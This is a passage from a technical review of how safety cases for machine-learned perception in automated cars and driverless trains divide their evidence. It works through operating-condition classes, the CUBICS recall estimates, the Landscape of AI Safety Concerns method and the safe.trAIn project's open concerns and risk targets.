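| Upper bound on miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Bound on probability of a dangerous sequence | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Contribution to the sum | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to about 1 in 10,000, and crowded scenes account for 89% of that. The detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes, but their bound is high because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much worse miss rate. Pooling all the frames would have made the total about a tenth as large, because the many nominal frames would have made up for the shortage of crowded ones. With as many crowded frames as nominal ones and the same measured miss rates, the total would fall to less than an eighth of its current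 value. The team should therefore collect more crowded frames before trying to improve the model for crowds.

The example demonstrates the arithmetic but does not show that the detector is safe. Salay and colleagues assume that intersections are 500 metres apart, that the car meets a stopped car at every one, and that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash. Under these assumptions, their bound would allow about one crash in 125 hours of driving at the car's top speed of 40 km/h. They also treat misses in successive frames as independent, which they acknowledge is wrong for unusual-looking cars.

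The weights need their own evidence. Salay and colleagues suggest weather records for rain and sunlight, and sales statistics for vehicle colours and shapes. These figures vary by region, and some also depend on the driving situation. For example, poor visibility from rain is more common when the road is slippery, so a yearly average for rain would be too low for a hazard involving skidding.

### Micro operational design domains

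Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*, divide a component's inputs into micro operational design domains (μODDs), small areas defined by a fine-grained description of the ODD. They first break the acceptable risk down into performance targets for each learned component, then test against those targets in each μODD. Because they consider full test coverage infeasible, they allocate tests by risk. A μODD with pedestrians close to the car at night would probably receive more tests than one with an empty road at noon.

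Thomas and Conrad's proposal for trains relies on μODDs. For each one, developers would confirm that the training data represent it properly and that the component performs properly in it. Thomas and Conrad also suggest writing down the required behaviour for each μODD, with example inputs and correct outputs, and then using explanation methods to find the parts of the network that produce that behaviour. This could restore some of the traceability that learned components lack, but it remains a proposal.

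Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, apply μODDs to a shunting locomotive in a simulation of the Munich North rail yard. They start with an easy case in which the locomotive moves from one track to another under a clear sky, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They then divide the route into four sections, starting a new one wherever the track layout becomes more complex. The obstacles are plain cubes, placed either on the locomotive's path or on a neighbouring track. They run each of eight scenario variations once without a cube and once with each of six cube sizes, from 0.5 to 3 metres, for a total of 56 test runs.

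The tests revealed different faults on different parts of the route. The locomotive's software reliably detected cubes smaller than 2 metres, but with its default settings it failed to recognise larger ones. Near the switches, the locomotive stopped for cubes on the neighbouring track. The digital map described 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points, so the software incorrectly predicted the locomotive's path on curves. In the last section, the locomotive drove past its destination because the software had no function for stopping there. A single pass rate for the whole route would have combined these faults, although only the first is a failure to detect an obstacle.

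The obstacle detector was a conventional algorithm that groups nearby lidar points, so these results support the way of dividing the task but are not evidence about learned components. Schäfer and Cichon also tested only in fine weather. To argue that the locomotive is safe throughout its ODD, they would need to add μODDs for rain, darkness and the yard's other operations.

### A tree of partial operational domains

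A team can also start with one simple set of conditions and extend it step by step. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does this for a camera component that finds lane markings on a US highway. It represents the ODD as a tree, with branches for scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. A partial operational domain (POD) is a subset of this tree that describes a specific set of circumstances.

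The team writes performance requirements for the first POD, such as minimum recall and precision. It then creates new PODs by varying attributes that affect the component. For example, if the first POD has sunny weather and the second differs only in having rain, merging them produces a tree with both "sun" and "rain" under "weather". The team continues until the merged tree covers everything in the ODD that matters to the component. It attaches each set of performance requirements to one or more PODs, which specify the conditions in which those requirements must hold.

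Shahbeigi and colleagues also tag each attribute in the ODD that they exclude from the tree, so a reviewer who compares the ODD with the merged tree can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. For example, road surface quality affects lane detection and belongs in the tree, but ambient temperature may be irrelevant. Excluding irrelevant attributes keeps the number of PODs down and gives the team a criterion for when to stop dividing.

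Merging the tested conditions into one tree can make coverage look better than it is. Suppose a team tests the component on a sunny day, a rainy day and a clear night. The merged tree then contains sun, rain, day and night, although nobody has tested a rainy night. The team therefore needs a list of the combinations it has tested as well as the tree. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) concludes that an ODD is too complex for tree-like structures and recommends more general models that also capture the logical relationships between its elements.

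### Situations as combinations

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) avoids this problem by creating a class for every combination of operating conditions from the start. It uses a few context dimensions, each with a fixed set of values, and calls each combination of values a situation. Rain (yes or no), wind (high or low) and time (day or night) give eight situations. This method includes combinations that a team extending a tree might not think of, such as fog at dawn, but many situations will be rare and have little data.

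### What makes a division usable

The weighted sum works only if the classes are disjoint and complete. Rain and night overlap, so a team that used them as two classes would count rainy nights twice. The team can avoid this by using "rain only", "night only" and "both", with a fourth class for everything else. A remainder class makes any list formally complete, but it can also contain difficult conditions that nobody has identified. Salay and colleagues plan to separate these from the ordinary cases in later work.

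The conditions should also be relevant to failure. One systematic way to find them is CV-HAZOP, a version of HAZOP for computer vision. The team models the vision process, identifies what could disturb each part, and filters the results for its task and ODD. The team still needs to check its choice of conditions against data, because an expected difference may not appear, as with the crowded scenes. Failure rates should also be fairly constant within each class. If a detector mostly misses people in dark clothing, a "night" class still averages over two groups with very different failure rates.

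Testers can use a class only if they can identify it in the data. Herd and colleagues had to choose conditions that the labels in their data set supported. A car that changes its behaviour in certain conditions must also recognise them while driving. A learned detector for these conditions would need its own training, ODD and safety argument, which is why *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes such detectors from its method for deciding whether an input lies inside the ODD.

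Finally, there must be few enough classes to test, which often conflicts with the other criteria. Splitting classes by another attribute makes them more uniform, but it also multiplies the number of classes.

### How quickly the classes multiply

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 factors that can degrade a car's camera, such as a scratched lens, low light or an unstable power supply. Each factor has only two or three states, but combining all of them freely would give more than 100 million situations.

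Shahbeigi and colleagues reduce the number of situations by sorting the factors into five groups and combining states only within each group. They also remove impossible or contradictory combinations, which cuts the group for wear and handling from 144 situations to 108. This leaves 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations in the five groups, or 252 in total. Combining states across the groups as well would give about 80.6 million. Because lens scratches and low light are in different groups, none of the 252 situations combines a scratched lens with low light. The researchers leave the problem of scale to future work, in which they hope to find the most critical situations and test those first.

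Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use physics to reduce the number of combinations in an aviation example. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* studies VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Only five variables describe an encounter. The paper divides the difference in altitude into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60. The fifth variable, the previous advice, has nine possible values. This gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

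Stefani and colleagues remove two variables by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by ignoring the previous advice, because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. This leaves 192,000 combinations. They then remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically or cannot reach each other in time. With 10 seconds left, for example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at most 3,200 feet per minute can change its altitude by only about 530 feet, so it cannot collide with one flying level 1,000 feet above it. These rules reduce the number to 76,416.

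The physical rules are easy to justify because they exclude only combinations that are impossible or harmless under the stated assumptions, but most of the reduction came from removing the two variables. A safety case that used the smaller number would have to state that it does not cover encounters where the other aircraft is climbing or descending.

Stefani and colleagues then checked how many of the remaining combinations their existing simulation data covered. The data had 1.97 million rows but included only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. This is not surprising, because the researchers had not designed the earlier simulations for coverage, but it shows that a very large data set can leave most of an ODD untested. The method also lists the missing combinations, which the team can turn into new simulations.

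### How CUBICS estimates recall in each situation

When a situation has little data, its measured failure rate may be far from the true one. CUBICS therefore attaches an explicit measure of uncertainty to each estimate, using a system called subjective logic. An opinion in subjective logic consists of belief *b* that the component behaves correctly, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which always add up to 1. To calculate them, add the number of successes *r*, the number of failures *s* and a constant *W* to get a total *T*. Each part of the opinion is then a share of that total:

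*b* = *r*/*T*, *d* = *s*/*T* and *u* = *W*/*T*

The constant *W*, set to 2 here, determines how much evidence is needed to reduce the uncertainty. The expected success rate is E = *b* + *a* · *u*, where the base rate *a* is the success rate assumed before any evidence. With *a* = 0.5 and no observations, the uncertainty is 1 and the expected success rate is 0.5. As observations accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks towards zero and the base rate matters less.

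Herd and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data with eight situations whose failure rates they had chosen. After 5,000 rounds, the estimates had converged towards the true rates, though they remained less certain for the rarer situations. This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

They then trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images, and evaluated it on the 10,000 validation images. Each person in the images counted as one trial, which succeeded if the detector found that person.

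| Condition | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 does not show how well the detector works in fog, because the foggy images contain only 22 of the almost 25,000 people. If the detector had missed all 22, the pooled recall would still have rounded to 0.653.

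A sample of 22 people is too small to show precisely how bad the detector is in fog. It found 5 of them, a raw recall of 0.227, and taking the base rate into account raises the estimate to 0.250. Its probability distribution gives a 95% range of roughly 0.10 to 0.44. Even the top of that range is well below the recall in clear daylight, so the detector probably has a serious problem in fog. Herd and colleagues recommend either restricting its use in such conditions or collecting more data there. The rainy-night result is based on 375 people and is clearer evidence of a weakness in the model.

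The table also shows that the detector missed about a third of people even in clear daylight, a slightly higher share than in the pooled data, so bad weather cannot explain most of its misses. Distance and partial concealment may matter more. Herd and colleagues note that missing a nearby, fully visible person is more dangerous than missing a distant one who is mostly hidden, but they count both misses equally. A safety case that divided this detector's task only by weather and time of day would probably leave out important conditions.

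#### Combining the situations again

CUBICS can also combine the estimates for each situation into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs. For people, this gives the same expected recall as pooling, 0.653, because the weights come from the same images. In a foggier region, the weights would change and the combined recall would probably be lower.

The uncertainty differs much more, by a factor of about 21. It is 0.00174 when the situations are kept apart and 0.000081 when they are pooled. For bicycles, cars and trucks the factor ranges from 15 to 25. Keeping the situations apart preserves the uncertainty from those with little data and adds the uncertainty about how often each one occurs. Both figures are small, so a reader who saw only the combined estimate could easily overlook the problem in fog. The separate estimates are therefore more useful in a safety case.

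#### Mislabelled conditions and other weak points

These estimates depend on correct labels for the conditions. To test this, Herd and colleagues reassigned up to half of the clear-day results to two harder conditions, snowy nights and foggy dawns, as if someone had mislabelled the images. Recall on snowy nights, which had plenty of data, rose moderately. Even a small amount of mislabelling visibly affected recall at foggy dawn.

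Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty increased with mislabelling, and conclude that wrong labels mainly make the situations look more alike and do not lead to overconfidence. However, their formula suggests that wrong labels could cause overconfidence in rare situations. If 1% of the clear-day results were mislabelled as fog, they would add about 42 people, 27 of whom the detector had found. The expected recall in fog would double from 0.25 to 0.50, while the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. A safety case should therefore include a check of the labels for its rarest classes, where a person can often review every image.

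The condition can also be uncertain while the system is operating. CUBICS then divides each result between the possible situations. If the car estimates an 80% probability of rain and the detector misses someone, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one.

The choice of base rate matters only when data are scarce. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the expected recall by less than 0.001 in clear daylight, but from 0.217 to 0.283 in fog. In an extreme case, the validation images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives an expected recall of 0.333 with an uncertainty of 0.667. That is more sensible than concluding from one truck that recall is exactly zero, but the 0.333 comes entirely from the base rate, so it is not evidence that the detector finds a third of such trucks.

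CUBICS also gives old and new observations equal weight, so its estimates can become outdated if the detector's performance changes. A realistic ODD with dozens of dimensions would produce a huge number of situations, most with almost no data. Herd and colleagues propose grouping these situations into hierarchies, but they have not yet tested this approach.

### No list of conditions is complete

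The main objection to all these methods is that nobody can list every condition that might cause a failure. Herd and colleagues accept that their combined estimate cannot account for conditions nobody has thought of, and say that every scenario-based approach shares this limitation. The weights add up to 1 only over the listed conditions and whatever the team has put in the remainder class, so the weighted sum may look complete even if conditions are missing.

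Recording excluded attributes, as in the lane-marking study by Shahbeigi and colleagues, partly answers the objection. If a lane detector later fails in extreme heat, investigators can find the decision to exclude temperature and reconsider it. But the record covers only attributes that someone considered, so it would not help with a condition missing from the ODD.

Teams can also add classes when failures reveal a new condition. Shahbeigi and colleagues expect this and require the team to update both the tree and its requirements. The team would then have to relabel its existing data, because the old classes already contain images of the new condition. Adding a class after a failure works well if the failure occurs in simulation or in shadow mode, where the component runs without controlling the vehicle, but it is much less acceptable if the first evidence of a missing class is an accident.

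Schäfer and Cichon use cubes to represent any obstacle of a given size, so their tests do not depend on a list of animals, people and lost cargo. This suits a detector that only checks whether something is in the way. But a learned camera detector may react to colour, texture or shape, so a test with cubes would not show that it recognises a person lying on the track.

Another response is to allow for unknown situations in the risk calculation. Salay and colleagues include a separate claim that limits the risk from hazardous situations outside their list. They give the example of a US catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% outside the list. Using this figure assumes that automated cars crash in the same kinds of situation as human drivers. The catalogue also covers driving situations, not conditions that affect perception,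 so an unknown kind of glare would still be hidden in the nominal class.

Situation coverage, the share of the listed combinations that the tests include, at least shows how much of the list remains untested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that their test data cover the whole ODD with enough completeness (leaving no gaps) and representativeness (reflecting how often conditions occur). *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds that the literature still lacks a comprehensive process for achieving both.

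High coverage is also limited evidence of safety. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) found little research on whether tests designed for situation coverage are good at finding faults. The method of Stefani and colleagues counts a combination as covered after one simulation, even if the system behaves incorrectly in it. They call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, and they point out that it applies only to the inputs as people describe them. A neural network may represent two very different inputs in almost the same way, or treat two similar ones very differently, and dividing the inputs by weather, light or altitude may not reveal this.

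## Dividing by known weaknesses of learned systems

A pedestrian detector could get excellent results for every type of error, in every kind of weather, because its test images are almost identical to its training images. Dividing the results more finely would not reveal the problem, since every class would draw on the same flawed test set. Some safety cases therefore divide the argument by AI safety concerns, the underlying weaknesses typical of learned systems. Each concern becomes a problem class, and the developers must show that the weakness is absent or sufficiently reduced.

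### From a weakness to a hazard

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) defines a safety concern as the source of a functional insufficiency in a deep neural network. The rest of the chain, from triggering condition to hazard, is much the same as in Burton's causal model, but here the problem classes are the causes rather than the errors. For example, a network may never have trained on anything like a newly introduced stop sign. The gap in its training is the concern, and the new sign is the triggering condition. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive past it. If it mistakes the sign for another that also requires a stop, the car stops and no hazard arises.

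Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch argue that tackling wrong outputs directly is not enough, because the same wrong output can have several causes that need different remedies. A network might miss a stop sign because there is a sticker on it or because the sign is of an unfamiliar type. Training on deliberately altered images could help with stickers but probably not with unfamiliar signs. A list of concerns is also easier to reuse in other projects than a list of remedies, because remedies depend on the particular system.

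Their list contains fourteen concerns, grouped by origin so that each group can go to the engineers best placed to deal with it.

| Origin | Concerns |
|---|---|
| The open world | Nobody can specify the ODD in full detail; the data do not cover it sufficiently; conditions change over time |
| Data | Leakage between training and test sets; poor labels; bias; mismatch between the data and the conditions of use |
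| The network | Side effects of training choices; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Analysis and evaluation | Gaps between what developers intend, specify and build; test scores that ignore relevance to safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases |

Much of this work comes from Germany. A Bosch team published a list of nine concerns in 2020, which Abrecht and colleagues later reworked into these fourteen. KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI"), a government-funded project, studied how to argue for the safety of learned perception in automated cars. It was a forerunner of safe.trAIn, a project on driverless regional trains. Weiß, Drabek and colleagues report in *safe.trAIn* that the train project drew on KI Absicherung's experience of coordinating the ODD, AI development, the safety case and testing. Within the train project, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues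 (2024) then turned the published lists into a method for building a safety case, described in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*.

### The Landscape method

The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns is a method with four steps. First, a team of AI specialists, safety engineers and experts on the application lists the concerns that apply to their system. They start from published lists, add any new concerns they discover and remove those that do not apply. For example, a team that uses no synthetic data can leave out the problems of synthetic data.

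The team then breaks each concern into subgoals for its own system, until each is specific enough for a metric to provide meaningful evidence. "Lack of robustness", for example, is too broad to measure. For a regional train, the team might ask how well the detector works in fog and heavy rain, which would hardly matter for a vehicle that operates inside a factory.

Next, the team writes verifiable requirements for each subgoal, which are statements that evidence can show to be true or false. Many set a threshold for a metric, but some concerns are hard to express as a number. For poor model design choices, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring that developers justify their choices and that at least *n* independent experts review and approve the reasons. The value of *n* depends on how critical the application is.

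Finally, the team assigns metrics and mitigation measures to phases of the system's life cycle and applies them. Inaccurate labels, for example, arise during data collection, while drift in the operating conditions appears only after deployment. If the results do not meet a requirement, the developers make corrections and repeat the measurements until the requirement is met.

Schnitzer and colleagues record all this in a large table, with columns for the concern, life-cycle stage, requirement, metric or measure, and system component. An engineer can filter it to see everything due at one stage, and the team can spot concerns that no measure covers yet.

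### The track detector of a driverless train

The safe.trAIn project aimed to produce a safety case for a regional train with no driver on board. It ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with 16 partners, led by Siemens. Röhrig (2025) explains in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, a report for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, that driverless trains have so far run mainly on closed systems such as metros. On regional lines, the driver has always had to watch for obstacles.

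Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate their method on one component, the track detector, and cover three concerns. For each pixel of a camera image, the detector outputs 1 if the pixel belongs to the track and 0 if it does not. The main metric is the mean IoU, calculated here from pixels instead of boxes.

| Concern | Subgoal | Verifiable requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | A labelling process ensures accurate labels | The process follows quality guidelines; annotators pass a test on them |
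| Inaccurate labels | The developers have checked the labels and measured how errors affect the model | People review more than *x*% of the labels; training on inaccurate labels changes performance by no more than a set amount |
| Inaccurate labels | Software finds inaccurate labels and the developers resolve them | The developers correct or remove every image whose estimated label accuracy is below a threshold |
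| Synthetic data | The model performs similarly on real and synthetic images | The difference in mean IoU stays within a threshold |
| Synthetic data | The model perceives real and synthetic images similarly | The difference in its internal activations stays within a threshold |
| Lack of robustness | Robustness to deliberate attacks is not relevant here | Experts approve a written argument |
| Lack of robustness | The detector copes with difficult conditions in the ODD | Performance reaches a threshold in every listed condition |
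| Lack of robustness | A search reveals no unknown weaknesses | Performance on the cases from the search reaches a threshold |

#### Inaccurate labels

The detector learns what a track is from its labels, so annotators need a common definition. If one marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track structure, the labels contradict each other. Schnitzer and colleagues worry more about systematic labeling errors than random ones. Neural networks can often learn well despite random errors, but they may learn a systematic error as if it were correct.

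To find out how much label errors matter, the developers train two copies of the model. One learns from accurate labels and the other from labels that the developers have deliberately corrupted. They then test both copies on separate, accurately labelled images and require that

|PI(accurate) − PI(inaccurate)| ≤ ε

PI is the performance indicator, here mean IoU, and ε is a threshold set in advance. If the copies score 0.92 and 0.89, the difference of 0.03 would pass with an ε of 0.05 and fail with an ε of 0.02. Schnitzer and colleagues do not give a value for ε. The result applies to the real detector only if all the models share the same training setup. The corrupted labels should also resemble the mistakes that annotators make.

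The proposed automatic check uses confident learning, a statistical technique that estimates how the recorded labels relate to the unknown true ones. It makes this estimate with a separate model, so the quality of that model limits the quality of the results.

#### Synthetic data

Accidents and other dangerous scenes are rare on railways, so developers may have to train and test with artificial images. The detector may behave differently on these than on real ones, a problem called the reality gap. The most direct check is to compare its mean IoU on both kinds of image. A small difference does not mean the detector is good, because it could be equally bad on both. The averages could also match by coincidence, for example if the detector performed poorly on rain in real images and on darkness in artificial ones.

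Schnitzer and colleagues consider this comparison insufficient because it depends heavily on the chosen data sets, so they add a check on the network's activation patterns, meaning how strongly its artificial neurons respond to an image. The developers record these responses for real and synthetic images and compare the two distributions. If the distributions differ by more than a set amount, the synthetic data are questionable. The check can show that the network responds differently to real and synthetic images, but not whether the difference affects safety.

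For both comparisons, the real and synthetic sets need similar content. If only the synthetic set contained a lot of snow, the developers might mistake the effect of the snow for a reality gap.

#### Lack of robustness

The project excluded deliberate attacks, such as images altered to fool the detector, because it rated them extremely unlikely in its risk analysis. Schnitzer and colleagues also doubt that testing against such attacks brings much benefit. A safety case may exclude a risk this way, but its conclusion then depends on the risk analysis, and the developers would have to reconsider the exclusion if attacks on trains became more likely.

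That leaves natural disturbances. From the ODD, Schnitzer and colleagues derive six groups of conditions: sensor noise, difficult lighting, bad weather, partly hidden tracks, geometric changes to the image, and problems on the camera such as dust or droplets. The detector has to reach a threshold in each:

PI(D*ᵢ*) ≥ v*ᵢ* for every condition *i*

D*ᵢ* is a set of images for condition *i*, and v*ᵢ* is a threshold that reflects how likely and how severe the condition is. This subgoal divides the task by operating condition within the single concern of robustness. Because real images of every condition are scarce, the developers alter ordinary images, for example by changing brightness and contrast. These altered images are a form of synthetic data, so they are convincing evidence of robustness only if the developers can also show that the reality gap is harmless.

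Schnitzer and colleagues recognise that their list of conditions may be incomplete, so they add a "counterfactual analysis", a search for unknown conditions that make the detector perform worse. Such a search can find weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain. They present all these metrics as illustrations and do not claim that the metrics are sufficient.

### Which concerns remained open

In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report the results for the train's whole obstacle detection function. They identify suitable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns on the project's list. For nine of these, including overfitting, robustness, inaccurate labels and hardware problems, the evidence comes mainly from tests and measurements. For the other eight, such as untrustworthy data sources and poor design choices, it comes mainly from reviews, documentation and sound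 development processes.

The project could not show that it had dealt with four concerns.

| Concern | What the developers would need | Why it remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | Evidence that the gap does not make the detector unsafe | Ways to measure the gap exist, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates its absence |
| Unreliability in corner cases | A way to find the corner cases of the ODD, good performance in them, and reliable detection of unfamiliar scenes during operation | The project had no sufficient method |
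| Uncertainty | Evidence that they have reduced each kind of uncertainty enough, and reliable monitoring during operation | The project did not address the topic |
| Data drift | A monitor that notices falling performance and changing conditions in real time | Methods exist, but the project did not apply them to this train |

Data drift may be the easiest of these to resolve, since a later project could start by trying existing methods. Uncertainty is harder to judge because safe.trAIn did not attempt it. The reality gap and corner cases probably need new research.

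The project did produce tools that could help with corner cases. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes PROWL, which detects objects outside the ODD without needing labelled examples of them. Weiß and colleagues describe Semantic Performance Discrepancy, which looks for groups of people on which a detector performs much worse than average. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, to label each pedestrian by attributes such as age and clothing, then searches combinations of up to four attributes for such groups.

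The team used this tool to identify the five weakest groups for a pedestrian detector on RailSem19, a public set of railway images. But CLIP's labels were much less reliable on real images than on synthetic ones, especially for accessories and posture. Wrong labels can suggest weaknesses that do not exist. The tool also needs varied data, so it cannot find a corner case that is missing from the images.

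Zeller and Schnitzer classify another concern, concept drift, as irrelevant because they expect the obstacles to change little over time. They note that a person will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. However, Abrecht and colleagues note that fashion and new technologies can change a network's inputs. People may dress differently in twenty years, or leave new kinds of vehicle on the track. A safety case could cover these changes under data drift, but that concern is still open.

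#### How strong the evidence is for the other 17

Having a suitable method for addressing a concern does not mean that the component has passed a test. The project defined no thresholds for its metrics, so Weiß and colleagues could assess only qualitatively how much each metric contributed to the safety case. Some of the 17 concerns also depend on others that are still unresolved. For example, robustness does when it is tested with altered images.

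The inspection company TÜV NORD, one of the project partners, assessed the resulting safety case. Its *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* concludes that the approach seems suitable in principle, but that developers must apply it more completely and thoroughly in many places. In particular, they need better proof that their measures are as effective as they claim. The evidence was less mature than it would be for conventional software. The project had also not yet examined whether its software tools were suitable, although an error in a training tool can end up in the model and be hard to find there.

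Some of these shortcomings may come from the project's circumstances rather than the method. According to Röhrig, missing test data delayed the work, and the final safety case was ready only near the end of the project. TÜV NORD reports that the detection system had not reached its required range of 600 metres, so the project could not have produced a finished safety case for a working train in any event.

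### Is the list complete, and how good is good enough?

Developers who argue this way conclude that the component is safe because they have resolved every concern on their list. That conclusion follows only if the list is complete, and nobody has been able to show that any such list is complete.

Comparing the two lists illustrates the problem. Abrecht and colleagues include test scores that ignore relevance to safety, such as those that count a missed distant object the same as a missed nearby one. The train project's 22 concerns have no clear counterpart to this. The train list includes problems with hardware and integration, which Abrecht and colleagues leave out because they assume that the rest of the system is free of faults. Some differences are expected because the lists have different purposes, but a team that relied on only one could miss something important. Schnitzer and colleagues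 acknowledge that a team can also miss things when it breaks a concern into subgoals.

The other objection is that identifying a concern does not establish how good the evidence has to be. A team can know that robustness matters without knowing whether a mean IoU of 0.85 in fog is enough. Some metrics are even harder to relate to safety. Neuron coverage, for example, measures the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, and there is no established level that shows a detector is safe enough.

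Zeller and Schnitzer reply that the published lists reflect the state of the art and are comparable to established ways of identifying hazards. They do not claim that the lists are complete, and they recommend adding concerns that come up in a particular application. This is a reasonable answer to the first objection, because no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. But the safety case should then claim only that the developers have dealt with all the concerns they know of.

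Schnitzer and colleagues recommend relying on a team of domain experts, safety engineers and AI specialists to judge thresholds. They warn that fixed thresholds can create false confidence when it is unclear how a component's score affects the whole system, so the team should discuss the evidence and document why it is adequate.

Expert judgement is a weaker answer because experts need a standard to judge the evidence against. The safe.trAIn partners included Siemens, Fraunhofer and three inspection companies, yet the project set no thresholds. Weiß and colleagues expect a quantitative assessment to become possible once someone derives thresholds or safety targets for a real system. This suggests that the project lacked a target for the whole train more than expertise.

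The railway standards do not fill this gap. EN 50716 advises against machine learning for software at safety integrity levels 1 to 4. Röhrig thinks developers can depart from this advice if they justify doing so for the specific application. But they then have to prove in each case that their measures are effective enough for the required level, because no ready-made set of measures exists.

It is also unclear how many metrics a concern needs. The project team discussed checking whether its metrics covered all the evidence the GSN argument requires, but this works only if that argument is complete and of good quality. The team also considered comparing the metrics with those in the standards, which turned out to be too abstract. Several metrics may measure nearly the same thing, so Weiß and colleagues counted those based on similar principles only once.

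Schnitzer and colleagues accept that resolving the concerns does not give an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm. They see the method as one part of a larger safety case that increases confidence in the other parts. The two objections matter much less for that limited role than for a safety case that relies only on resolving the concerns.

### Comparison with errors and conditions

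Dividing by concern is most useful for finding faults that distort the test results. Suppose the train needs the location of the whole track, but annotators mark only the metal rails because the labelling guidelines define the track that way. The detector learns this definition, and the test labels contain the same mistake, so its mean IoU is high in sunshine, rain and darkness. A review of the labelling guidelines could reveal the problem, but counting errors or separating weather conditions would not. Similarly, if neighbouring frames from one video end up in both the training and test sets (leakage), the measured recall may be too high in every condition.

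The concerns are less helpful for deciding which errors matter. In the road-surface example, only wrongly reporting "dry" was dangerous, but a general robustness requirement could treat wrongly reporting "not dry" as equally serious. A list of weaknesses may also miss a lane detector that accurately follows an old marking, because the detector is doing what its developers trained it to do. Finding these problems requires analyzing the vehicle's hazards.

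Unlike operating conditions, concerns also cannot be combined in a weighted sum. "Inaccurate labels" has no frequency to use as a weight, and a single missed pedestrian might result from poor labels, too little data and a brittle network together.

A safety case can therefore use errors and conditions to structure its claims about how often the component fails, and use the concerns to support the claim that those failure rates are trustworthy. A claim about recall on rainy nights, for example, needs accurate labels, test images the model has not seen and, if the rain is artificial, evidence that it is realistic enough.

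Linking the concerns to particular results in this way also helps a team decide which concern to tackle first. *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual test field in which the train project simulated realistic scenarios to evaluate how robust its AI was. Every result from that test field depends on how closely the simulation matches a real railway, so the reality gap is probably the most urgent of the project's four open concerns.

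## Giving each subgoal a numerical target

The safe.trAIn project set no thresholds for its metrics. According to Thomas and Conrad, however, it considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate for the function as a whole, which would let a train miss one obstacle in a hundred. A subgoal's target needs to start from a figure like this, with a justified method for translating it into something a developer can test, such as recall in rain.

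### Where the accepted risk comes from

European railway rules allow three ways to set an acceptable risk: following a recognised code of practice, estimating the risk explicitly, or comparing the new system with a similar one already in use. Thomas and Conrad find difficulties in applying each of them to obstacle detection.

No generally accepted code of practice covers safety-critical machine learning, on railways or elsewhere. Where a code exists for other technology, it supplies numbers directly. Aviation regulators tie the tolerable rate of a failure to the severity of its effects. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of a "minor" failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, which may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Railway engineers can borrow from the existing safety integrity levels. *Probabilistic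 Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses the level 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour for a driverless freight train. It justifies this level on the grounds that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

An explicit estimate starts from how often a dangerous event occurs and how severe it is. Research that Thomas and Conrad cite used this approach for several automated driving functions and arrived at integrity levels from 1 to 3, with 3 only in exceptional cases. Thomas and Conrad extend that research to reach the 1% figure, but they do not show the calculation.

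Existing driverless metros are difficult to use for comparison because they operate on protected tracks, so the railway industry is discussing the human train driver as a reference. The available figures for drivers conflict. A simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours would lead to fairly strict targets for the machine. But an accident analysis by Lahneche and colleagues found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they have little chance of seeing an obstacle and braking in time. By that measure, a machine that avoided 35% would be better than a person. Thomas and Conrad conclude that the industry needs to revisit the comparison, and a German working group is developing a specification of human performance for this purpose.

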